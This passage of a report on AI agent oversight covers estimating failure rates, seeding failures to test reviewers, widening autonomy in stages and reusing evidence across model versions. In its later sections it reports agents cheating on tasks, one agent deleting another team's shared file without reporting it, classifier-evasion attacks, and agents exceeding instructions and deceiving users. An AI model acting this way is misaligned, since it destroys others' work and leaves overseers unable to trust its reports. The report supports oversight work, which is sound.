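The estimate itself may not show that anything is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to count actions missing from an agent's logs. The main test replayed agents' recorded work while logging components shut down and restarted. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, though another 23 runs had to be set aside. That result depended on a different kind of record, which showed what the work had changed by the end. With only the two ordinary logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of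 the 277 runs.

Theodoro also simulated logs that lost a fifth more of the actions that the record of changes couldn't show. The interval was then barely wider than before, but it contained the true count only 19% of the time. So the best second reviewer looks at different evidence from the first. If one person reads the agent's code, the other could compare the database before and after the change.

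### Why people miss rare failures

People are more likely to miss something they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and want more convincing evidence before they report one.

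Experts have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 X-rays with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same X-rays in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but people would normally be more careful with patients they believe are real.

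In these results, radiologists still missed fewer cancers overall when cancers were rarer, despite the loss of attention. They missed 6 cancers per 100 cases when half of the cases had cancer, and 0.3 per 100 when 1% did. Likewise, an agent whose failures became 50 times rarer would be much safer even if its reviewers missed 2.5 times as large a share of them.

When an agent's failures become extremely rare, reviewers may miss such a large share of them that no fewer escape. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a type of failure fell from 100 to 15 cases in 10,000 tasks, and the catch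 rate fell from 92% to 27%, the number of missed failures would rise from 8 to 11.

The percentages probably don't apply to code review, which doesn't involve searching an image. Still, a team whose reviewers normally see one faulty change in 200 shouldn't measure its catch rate in an exercise where half of the changes are faulty.

Psychologists have tried many ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem remained when people were forced to wait before answering or shown which parts of an image they had not looked at. A delay on an agent's "approve" button may therefore do little. Making targets more common works better. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) describes a study in which airport screeners were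 better at finding banned objects during a period when there were many, and kept some of that alertness when the objects became rare again.

Seeded failures can therefore improve review as well as measure it, though the benefit may be narrow. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare targets, the letters T and O. When every seeded target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If a team seeds only date errors, its reviewers may become good at finding date errors, and the measured catch rate may be too high for other kinds of errors.

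### What airports learned from seeding

Airports have used seeding the longest. Their X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of a small share of passengers' bags, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted one. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years.

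Separating stronger screeners from weaker ones with even modest reliability took roughly 100 seeds per screener, and more where a low score had consequences for the screener. Few software teams could seed that many failures per reviewer, but a team can pool results across its reviewers. To detect a fall in its overall catch rate from 80% to 60%, with the usual 80% power, it would need about 80 seeds before the fall and 80 after. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 before and 290 after.

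The airport could also check its seeded images against more realistic covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on the seeded images were more likely to find these items. But screeners found only 79% of the items, a lower share than of the seeded images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of the seeded images should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

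Part of the gap may come from seeds that look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of seeded images had visible flaws or showed unlikely situations, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the images. Their success rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or only more familiar with the seeds.

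A software team should therefore replace its seeds often and make them look like the agent's ordinary work, with the same style and tidy summary. It also has to make sure a seed can't do damage if reviewers approve it, for instance by having the release system automatically reject every seeded change.

Past failures that escaped review make especially good seeds because they were hard enough to catch that reviewers missed them once. Evans and colleagues included some X-rays taken one or two years before a woman's diagnosis, which a radiologist had read as normal although the cancer was visible in hindsight. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* reports that, in Dutch screening data, 21% of the cancers found promptly at follow-up screens had been missed at the previous one. Hindsight can exaggerate these figures, so whoever decides whether reviewers should have caught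 a failure ought to look at the original change before learning what went wrong.

### Catching failures in time

Whether a check catches a failure in time depends on how quickly the harm follows. Suppose a monitor takes 24 hours on average to notice a failure, and is equally likely to notice it in each hour that it remains unnoticed. If the harm occurs after *H* hours, the chance of catching the failure in time is 1 − e^(−*H*/24). The monitor would catch 4% of wrong payments that go out after an hour, and 39% of wrong prices that go live after 12 hours. If the team can restore deleted files for a week, the monitor would catch 99.9% of wrong deletions in time.

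A team can therefore raise *c* by delaying the harm, without improving its reviewers. The design of Anthropic's classifier partly follows this principle. It checks most shell commands before they run but lets the agent edit files inside the project unchecked, because people can review and reverse those edits later.

*Shall We Approve?* also tested a system that had no approver but let the agent undo its changes. The agent undid something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Undoing works only if someone or something notices the mistake, and it can't bring back a sent message.

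Seeding can also measure detection time. The team can record when each seed entered the system and when someone reported it, then compare these delays with how long each kind of failure takes to do harm. A median delay of two days is short enough for a fault in a monthly report but too long for a faulty payment.

### Failures nobody thought to seed

Teams can seed only the kinds of failure they can imagine, which may be a small share of those that exist. In *Active-SWE* (2026), coding agents searched software for bugs without bug reports, and human experts compared the valid bugs the agents found with those already on record. Recorded bugs made up only 10% of the valid bugs GPT-5.5 found and 48% of those Claude Opus 4.8 found. A catch rate based on recorded bugs would be weak evidence of how often unrecorded ones are caught.

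Checks can agree and still miss a failure. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models consistently make the same error, comparing them reveals no contradiction.

Some evidence suggests that better checks also catch failures their designers have not seen. After Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. But the same testers wrote both sets, so the new attacks may have resembled the old ones.

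A team can run a similar test by asking someone who doesn't know its review checklist to write some of the seeds, then reporting the catch rate for those separately. If reviewers catch 90% of familiar seeds and 50% of unfamiliar ones, 50% is the better guide to how often they will catch new failure modes.

The team can also estimate how much new kinds of failure could change its overall catch rate. Suppose it catches 80% of failures of known kinds, and a Good–Turing estimate from its failure log suggests that 15% of the next failures will be of new kinds. The seeds then cover 85% of the failures to come. The overall catch rate is 68% if review catches none of the new kinds and 83% if it catches all of them. Where an escaped failure would be very damaging, the team should plan for 68%.

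## Widening and narrowing an agent's autonomy

Once a team has estimated how often its agent fails and how many of those failures its checks catch, it can decide what the agent may do without asking. Few teams can keep reviewing everything the agent does, so they give it more freedom in stages. They should decide in advance what evidence would justify each stage and what would reverse it.

### Sorting tasks by what a mistake would cost

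A team can start by considering how hard each action is to undo. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions in banking into twelve classes on roughly this basis, and seven of those classes apply to most software teams.

| Action | How easily someone can undo it |
|---|---|
| Drafting text or code for a person | Fully |
| Opening a pull request | Easily |
| Merging code | Partly |
| Writing to a customer | With difficulty |
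| Releasing a payment | Not at all |
| Changing permissions or deploying to production | Not at all, and it makes other actions riskier |
| Creating further agents | Depends on what those agents then do |

By this measure alone, an agent that reads files unsupervised is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Reading is riskier when the files are sensitive.

The subject of a task is a poor guide to its risk. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for programmers, Osmani (2026) argues that a rewrite of payment code can justify more autonomy than a documentation job if the payment code has strong tests and is easy to roll back, while nobody has settled what the documentation should say. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it agrees with the expected-loss formula, in which tests raise *c* and easy rollback reduces the loss from an escape.

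The team then decides how often it can tolerate an escaped failure in each class. Suppose it would tolerate one every *T* months from an agent that does *N* tasks a month without review. The failure rate must then be at most 1/(*NT*), and by the rule of three the team needs 3*NT* clean runs to show that. At *N* tasks a month, those runs take 3*T* months, whatever the value of *N*.

| Class | Tolerable escapes | Clean record needed before review can stop |
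|---|---|---|
| Reversible edits | Three a month | One month |
| Messages to customers | One a year | Three years |
| Deleting production data | One in ten years | 30 years |

In practice, a clean record can justify giving the agent more autonomy only for the reversible edits. For the other two classes, the team needs to keep reviewing the actions, delay them before they take effect, or limit what the agent's account can do.

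The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Sort tasks by how costly and how reversible their failures are.
2. Set a tolerable number of escaped failures for each class, over a stated period.
3. Review everything in a class until its record supports that number.
4. Widen autonomy for one class and leave the rest alone.
5. Before doing so, write down what will reverse the step and who will reverse it.

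If a team widens two classes at once and failures rise, it won't know which change to undo. Osmani similarly advises against letting one agent do more alone while also running more agents together. Permissions can also combine. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, together doing something none could do alone. The team should therefore check what a new permission allows when combined with the old ones.

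### Confidence bootstrapping

The third step has a gap, because a team sometimes has to let an agent act before any record could prove it safe. Aircraft certifiers have the same problem. They require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, which might be a billion flights, but flight tests might provide only a thousand.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests how certifiers justify confidence in a new type of aircraft. At first they need confidence only in the next six months or so, when few aircraft of the type will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record justifies another six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping". It is their reconstruction of what certifiers do, and they proposed asking certifiers whether it was plausible.

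Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned the idea into a calculation, with self-driving cars as their example. The assessor states a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, let *x* be the chance that it would have got through the record so far without failing. The chance that it also gets through a further period *k* times as long is then

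[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. With *P* at 90% and *k* at 5, that value is about 0.7, so someone who begins 90% sure can be about 94% confident that the system will run without a failure for another five times as long as it already has. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the length of operation that meets a required level of confidence.

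Applied to an agent with 600 clean runs, their figures give these horizons:

| Prior confidence that the agent never fails in this way | Further runs with 95% confidence of no failure |
|---|---|
| 7% | 24 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 82% | 600 |
| 92% | 3,000 |
| 93% | 6,000 |

A difference of one percentage point in prior belief doubles the last horizon, and nobody can measure a belief that precisely. Long horizons therefore depend mostly on what the team believed before the agent started. Shorter horizons are easier to defend, and the team can extend them as the agent's record grows.

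The team also reaches the horizon sooner if it uses the agent more. A horizon of 3,000 runs lasts 15 weeks at 200 runs a week, but only three weeks at 1,000 runs a week. Bishop and colleagues found that a clean year justifies five more years for a fleet of cars of fixed size, but only about a year and a half for a fleet that grows at a steady rate.

The method relies on a believable chance that the failure never happens, so it suits a narrow claim, such as that the agent can't delete production data, better than a general claim about the agent's code. Over short periods, a very low failure rate is also enough. If the team is confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 runs, another 1,000 runs add at most about a 1% chance of failure.

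The weakness of bootstrapping is that someone accepts the early risk before the system is proven. The first stage relies almost entirely on prior belief, and experts have been badly wrong about carefully checked systems. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy its rocket. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), adds the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

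*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on self-driving cars, argues that building confidence gradually from incident-free test driving exposes other road users to undue risk. It makes the same objection to releasing updates in phases. It proposes basing confidence on the safety case, the full argument for why a vehicle is safe, rather than on driving alone.

This objection is strong where a failure would injure people who never agreed to the experiment, but much weaker for a code change that a programmer can reverse in ten minutes. A team can use bootstrapping freely for reversible work. For irreversible work, it can have the agent propose actions that a person carries out. This builds a track record without exposing people to the same risk, though the agent may behave differently once nobody is checking.

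### Switching rules from factory inspection

Factories have long had written rules for when to inspect less and when to resume fuller inspection. In acceptance sampling, inspectors test a random sample from each batch of goods and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch. The current international standard is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). A forerunner, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), sets out the switching rules simply.

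| Switch | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | They accept at least ten in a row with few defects in the samples, production is steady, and reduction seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one batch, or production becomes irregular |
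| Tightened to stopped | They reject a total of five batches under tightened inspection |

Inspection becomes lighter after ten good batches and returns to normal after one bad one. Later versions of the rules differ in detail. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, which charts an earlier ISO edition, gives a running score of at least 30 as the condition for reduced inspection, and the 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping some batches entirely. But inspection is still easier to tighten than to relax, since ISO describes tightening as automatic and reduction as a choice for whoever is responsible.

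Software teams easily end up with the opposite arrangement. People review an agent's work less as they get used to good results, without anyone deciding that they should, but restoring the earlier level of review requires a meeting.

Inspectors apply the rules separately to each class of defect, and to each producer and production process. For an agent, a good record on routine edits therefore doesn't justify lighter review of database migrations. The rules also require steady production, so a sudden change in the agent's task mix should return its work to normal review even if nothing has gone wrong.

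The 1989 plans are unsuitable where the acceptable defect rate is below 0.01%, because samples of practical size would almost never contain a defect. For the same reason, a team can't use switching rules to manage the risk of losing a customer database.

### A team with 200 changes a week

*MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, has a rule for inspecting units that arrive in a continuous stream, as an agent's changes do, rather than in batches. Inspectors check every unit until a set number in a row have no faults, then check only a fixed fraction. They return to checking everything after one faulty unit, an interruption of more than three working days, or a change in production conditions.

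Suppose an agent makes 200 reversible changes a week, and reviewers read all of them for three weeks without finding a failure. These 600 clean changes put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5%, or one failure a week. If the reviewers now read only a quarter of the changes, they would miss up to three failures every four weeks (800 × 0.5% × 0.75). The team had decided to tolerate three a month, so it can reduce review to this level.

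The reviewers have to pick their quarter of the changes at random. They might catch more failures by picking the changes that look risky, but their results would no longer show how often the changes they didn't review fail.

If the failure rate then rises to 2%, fully attentive reviewers who read 100 changes over the next two weeks have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one failure. But they may also see one when the failure rate hasn't risen.

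| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 reviewed changes | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 9% |
| 2% | 87% | 60% |

If the team restores full review after a single failure, it will sometimes do so when the agent has not gotten worse. If it waits for a second failure, it will have fewer false alarms, but if the failure rate rises to four times the bound, the team has a 40% chance of not noticing within two weeks. Restoring review after one failure seems better here, because a false alarm only leads to some extra reading.

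The team also needs to know how much damage failures could do before a reviewer finds one. If reviewers check a quarter of the changes, each failure has a one-in-four chance of being reviewed, so on average three get through before a reviewer finds the first. If reviewers catch only 80% of the failures they read, the average rises to four. The failure rate affects how quickly these failures occur, but not the average number that get through. A team can probably tolerate three bad reversible edits, but not three bad payments, so it shouldn't sample payments this way.

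Over a longer period, the rule partly corrects the team's mistakes. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, about 17% of its changes fall in periods of full review. At 0.5%, 83% do, because the agent keeps failing before it can complete another 600 clean changes. At 2%, it almost never leaves full review. With a steady failure rate and perfect reviewers, escapes never exceed about one per 1,000 changes in the long run. An agent that fails 0.27% of the time produces the most escapes, because it qualifies for lighter review fairly often but still fails often enough for errors to get through.

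### How far one failure should move trust

Restoring review after one failure is a precaution, and doesn't require the team to believe that the agent has become much worse. If the team starts with a uniform prior, treating every failure rate as equally likely, its estimate of the failure rate after any record is

(failures + 1) / (runs + 2)

After 1,000 clean runs, the estimated failure rate is 1/1,002, or 0.1%. If the next run fails, the estimate doubles to 2/1,003, or 0.2%, but the agent still probably gets 99.8% of tasks right. It would then take about another 1,000 clean runs, as many as in the original record, to bring the estimate back to 0.1%.

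Each new failure matters less when more are already on record. An agent with ten failures in 10,000 runs has an estimated failure rate of 0.11%, and an eleventh raises it to 0.12%.

A severe failure justifies a larger response than a minor one, even if both raise the estimated failure rate by the same amount. If a failure costs $100, doubling the rate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the expected loss from $0.10 to $0.20 per task. If it corrupts customer data and costs $20,000, the same doubling raises the expected loss from $20 to $40 per task, which would justify spending much more on review.

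A cause shared by several tasks also justifies a stronger response, but only for those tasks. Suppose the failure came from a calendar tool that only 21 of the 1,001 tasks used. The estimated failure rate is then 2/23, or about 9%, for tasks that use the tool and still about 0.1% for the rest. The team should take the calendar-tool tasks away from the agent and leave most of its other permissions alone. If the cause is something every task uses, such as the agent's standing instructions, the team has to narrow the agent's autonomy on all of them.

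How close together failures occur matters too. Salako and Zhao calculated how much further testing a self-driving car needs after failures, when the assessor isn't sure that tests are independent. More failures required more testing, and failures in a row required more testing than the same number spread out, because a run of failures suggests that one leads to another.

A single failure can end some kinds of trust. If a team lets an agent work unsupervised because they believe it can never delete production data, one deletion refutes that belief. In Bishop and colleagues' model, a single mishap also removes all confidence in future operation, which they consider reasonable for a system that should have had no mishaps so early.

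To tell these cases apart, the team has to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Such logs could support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tried to be cautious.

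### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

People's reactions can differ greatly from these calculations. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them based on accuracy. People who had seen the model work, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

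Later experiments mostly narrow the finding. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but its participants mostly had no chance to watch the algorithm fail. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of a computer's advice more than a human's. Together, these results suggest that people don't dislike algorithms as such but are harder on them than on humans after a mistake.

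All three studies had people make forecasts or estimates, and none followed anyone through months of work with the same tool. Reviewers on GitHub became more willing to approve agents' work over time, so one visible error evidently doesn't drive most users away. A team could overreact to a memorable failure in its first week and underreact to a less noticeable one a year later, and rules fixed in advance guard against both.

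In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This is consistent with developers' wish for agents whose actions they can limit, see and undo.

Agents that check other agents' work also react to failures, and their reactions vary by model. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had six models play a survival game in which checking a teammate's answer costs a coin and acting on a wrong one can be fatal. When a teammate was always right, four of the models checked roughly 60–85% less than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly checked the teammate who had failed, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 checked everyone.

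Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row early on, but 24% when the two failures were far apart, about the same as with no history. Chen treats this as a departure from simply counting the evidence. But an observer who suspects that failures come in clusters should respond more strongly to two in a row, as Salako and Zhao's results show, so the reaction may have been partly sensible. Chen ran each condition that included failures only ten times per model, so a team that uses agents as reviewers should test how its own agents respond.

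### Checking that a fix worked

After a failure, the team usually tries to fix the problem and then wants to restore the agent's autonomy. How long the team should wait depends mostly on whether it knows what triggers the failure.

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's tasks span two time zones, and the agent gets dates wrong in 20% of those. The failure then occurs about once in 1,000 tasks. After the fix, the team runs 14 tasks that span two time zones, and all of them succeed. If the fix had changed nothing, the probability of this would be only 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%.

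If the team doesn't know what triggers a failure, it can only watch for it in ordinary work. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure to show that the failure rate has fallen. At 200 changes a week, that takes 15 weeks if reviewers read every change and more than a year if they read only a quarter of them, so finding the trigger first is nearly always worth the effort.

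After 14 clean trials, the fix has probably helped, but the agent could still fail on as many as 19% of the triggering tasks. The team needs about 300 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%. It should also run the old version on the same 14 tasks. The old version would normally fail on about three of them, so if it fails on none, the tasks may not contain the trigger at all.

The team should also rerun a sample of its ordinary tasks, in case the fix has made something else worse. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may just make the failure rate go up and down, without any lasting decline.

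After a repair, the agent shouldn't immediately regain its earlier autonomy. When factories resume inspection after a stoppage, they start at the tightened level, and a team can likewise return the affected class to full review until it has a new clean record. Other classes can keep their records if the repair was confined to one tool. A new model or a change to the agent's general instructions could affect every class, so after either one, the old records no longer count in full.

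## Carrying evidence over to new models, tasks and users

When a team switches to a new model, it has to decide how much of the old model's record still counts. Starting over is slow. At 200 tasks a week, a team needs 150 weeks, nearly three years, to collect the 30,000 clean runs needed to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

New models arrive much sooner than that. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By 17 November 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan had a report on GPT-6.2 Astra in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, and OpenAI had released at least four other versions in between. A team that adopted every version would have used each one for about ten weeks on average, long enough for 2,000 runs and an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. The team could stay on one version for longer, since a launch doesn't retire the previous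 model, but even a full year would give it only 10,400 runs, enough to support a failure rate below about 1 in 3,500.

### Keeping the old record or discarding it

The simplest policy is to treat the new model as if it were the old one and keep the whole record. Based on 30,000 clean runs, the team would expect at most about one failure a year. If the new model fails once in 1,000 tasks, it will fail about ten times a year, and the team will probably have relaxed its review because of the old model's record.

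The opposite policy is to discard the record at every change. This is safer, but a team that changes models every ten weeks would never establish a bound tighter than 0.15%, even after ten excellent models in a row. It would also treat a minor update like a change of supplier.

Regulators in other industries have long accepted a changed system if it is no worse than the one before. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) cites the "globally at least equivalent" rule in transport safety and the "substantial equivalence" rule at the US Food and Drug Administration. These rules don't specify how much weight to give this judgement relative to new evidence, so assessors often reuse all of the old record or none of it.

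### Giving the old record partial credit

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a middle way that uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable belief consistent with what the assessor can defend. In their example, a self-driving car has a clean record from autumn and winter and is about to drive in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor supplies three things:

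- 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios.
- 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Data on driving conditions support this, since difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.
- The number of scenarios the car has completed without failure in each season.

Given these inputs, the method calculates the minimum confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. In the example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight for each. As the winter record grows, replacing each summer scenario takes more winter ones, because no amount of winter driving can remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

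The paper's confidence figures look too high. It reports 84.4% confidence after 200 clean summer scenarios alone, and 89.9% when 1,000 clean winter scenarios are added. But an assessor whose beliefs fit every input could be less confident. Suppose she gives a 70% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in both seasons, and 10% to a rate just over 1 in 1,000 in both. She gives another 10% to a car that never fails in winter but fails in just over 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and the last 10% to a car that always fails in winter but fails in only 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios. The same evidence makes her only 82.7% confident without the winter record and 84.7% confident with it. The winter record raises her confidence about as much as 160 more clean summer scenarios would, so the rough exchange rate holds up better than the percentages.

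The paper assumes that the car's software stays the same, and leaves software updates to future work. It therefore applies better to a team that gives an unchanged agent new tasks than to one that changes the model. The first team can count how many of the new tasks are of a difficult kind, much as the researchers counted bad driving conditions, but there is nothing similar to count inside a new model.

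The "no worse than before" assumption comes from work on changed systems. In 2020, Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues studied what an assessor can claim when a system is replaced by one thought to be better, and later papers applied the idea to improved self-driving cars. According to Salako and Muhammad, one of the later papers also accounts for the assessor's confidence that the system has no faults. They report that it shows data from before the change can strengthen a claim when data from after it are scarce.

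The hard part of carrying evidence over to a new model is showing that the model is no worse than the old one. The supplier's belief that it is better isn't enough. For example, calculator hacking became about three times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI was already checking for it.

A team can also get a rough answer by adding up the chances that each of its beliefs is wrong. If it is 95% sure that the old model failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the chance that at least one belief is wrong is at most 15%. The team can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new model meets the same standard. To get back to 95%, it needs stronger evidence that the new model is no worse, or runs of the new model without failures.

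### One supplier, very different models

Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks gives some reason to doubt that a good record with one of a supplier's models is evidence about the others. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

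In early December 2026, the tracker had results for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. A team that had built up a good record with Neon and then switched to Flash would have moved to a model that cheated nearly eight times as often in these tests.

Neon and Flash belong to different generations, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a supplier makes a small update. Knowing the supplier also gives users some indication of how much a model will cheat, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

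In other tests, models from one company behaved much alike. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reported on cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), and differences that small could easily be chance. So a record may well carry over from one version to the next, but the team can't know whether it does without testing the new model.

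Published cheating rates also depend on what the testers notice. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its figures show what its transcript-reading tool detected, and that the tool may have missed some cheating. In the British tests, neither asking the models whether they had cheated nor reading their reasoning revealed every case. An agent can also misunderstand a request without cheating.

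### What to rerun after an update

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, points out that most changes in an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it, for example when a supplier retires a model or another department changes the format of its data. Song proposes writing down what the agent must and must not do, attaching test scenarios to each rule, and rerunning the scenarios after every change. Song illustrates the method with constructed examples and doesn't claim to have tested it in an experiment.

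But Song's reason for testing each rule separately is persuasive. An update might raise an agent's overall accuracy from 86% to 91% while making it 4% worse at following a rule against leaking personal data, and anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would approve it.

The most useful scenarios are tasks the team's own agent has failed, which programmers collect in a regression set. The team should remove any personal data from these tasks and keep them in the set even after the current model handles them well, because the next model may not.

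A regression set can detect only the return of old problems. And if the team adjusts the agent's instructions until the agent passes every task in the set, it may still be no better at similar tasks outside the set. The team can guard against this by holding back some past failures and never using them to adjust the instructions.

Each task needs several trials, though even ten will usually miss a problem that occurs in 2% of attempts. Song sets the pass mark at 100% of trials for safety rules and 95% for quality rules. With 40 tasks and ten trials of each, an agent that fails 1% of trials has only a 2% chance of a perfect score. A team that requires success on every trial for all rules will therefore reject almost every update, and will probably start ignoring the requirement.

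After these tests, the team can give the new version a random share of real work while the old version does the rest. If the team splits 200 tasks a week evenly, a jump in the failure rate from 1% to 10% will usually show up within about a week. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each version, or 23 weeks, and by then the supplier will probably have released another version. Giving the new version only 20 tasks a week at first limits the damage it can do, but makes problems take even longer to detect.

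A staged rollout also can't reveal failures that take months to surface, such as a badly configured backup. Reviewers shouldn't know which version produced a change, or they may check the new version's work more closely and make it seem worse. If the new version is worse, Song recommends rolling back the instructions, tools, data sources and policies together with the model. A team that restores only the old model may be running a combination it has never tested.

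The reviewers need a new test as well, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which could cancel out the benefit of a lower failure rate. The team can seed the reviewers' work with failures from the new model's pre-release tests, which should resemble its later failures more closely than the old model's failures do. These seeds won't include any kind of failure that the pre-release tests missed.

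A change of users calls for the same care, even if the model doesn't change. New users may write vaguer requests, which raises *p*, or know less about the code they are reviewing, which lowers *c*. Rerunning old tasks would reveal neither problem, so the team has to grade a sample of the new users' real tasks and seed failures into their reviews.

Evidence about limits outside the model carries over best. If the agent's account has no permission to delete production data, the same block applies to the next model, and a quick test on a copy can confirm it works. A more capable model might still find another way to do the same damage, so the team should also check what else the account can reach.

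### Pooling evidence across users

A team that runs 200 tasks a week would need 150 weeks to collect 30,000 runs, but 150 such teams could collect them in one week. Pooling their results could therefore expose a rare failure mode while the model is still in use. This only works if the teams have similar tasks, report honestly and can see one another's results.

Finding similar tasks is harder than it sounds. OpenAI notes that an agent's performance depends on the model, the agent's surroundings and the software that connects the model to its tools. Suppose one of the 150 teams has an unusual set-up in which the agent fails on 1% of tasks, and it never fails for the other teams. The pooled failure rate is then 1 in 15,000, which is excellent for the group but no use to the one team with the problem.

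Unreported failures cause larger errors. If users report only one failure in ten, 30,000 runs with no reported failures support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. Companies may not report failures that embarrass them, and a team that can't see their logs can't check. Shared reports also need details about each failure. For cars, Salako and Muhammad describe logs that record the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions for every decision. A shared log for agents could likewise record the model version, tools, type of task and type of failure, and it would need the number of tasks attempted so that readers could calculate a failure rate.

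Incident collections usually can't show how common a failure is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both went beyond its instructions and was deceptive, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The collection proves that these failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate their frequency, partly because 18 of the incidents came from METR's own tests. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. That is only mildly reassuring, since an incident in which an agent succeeded would be the least likely to be in the collection.

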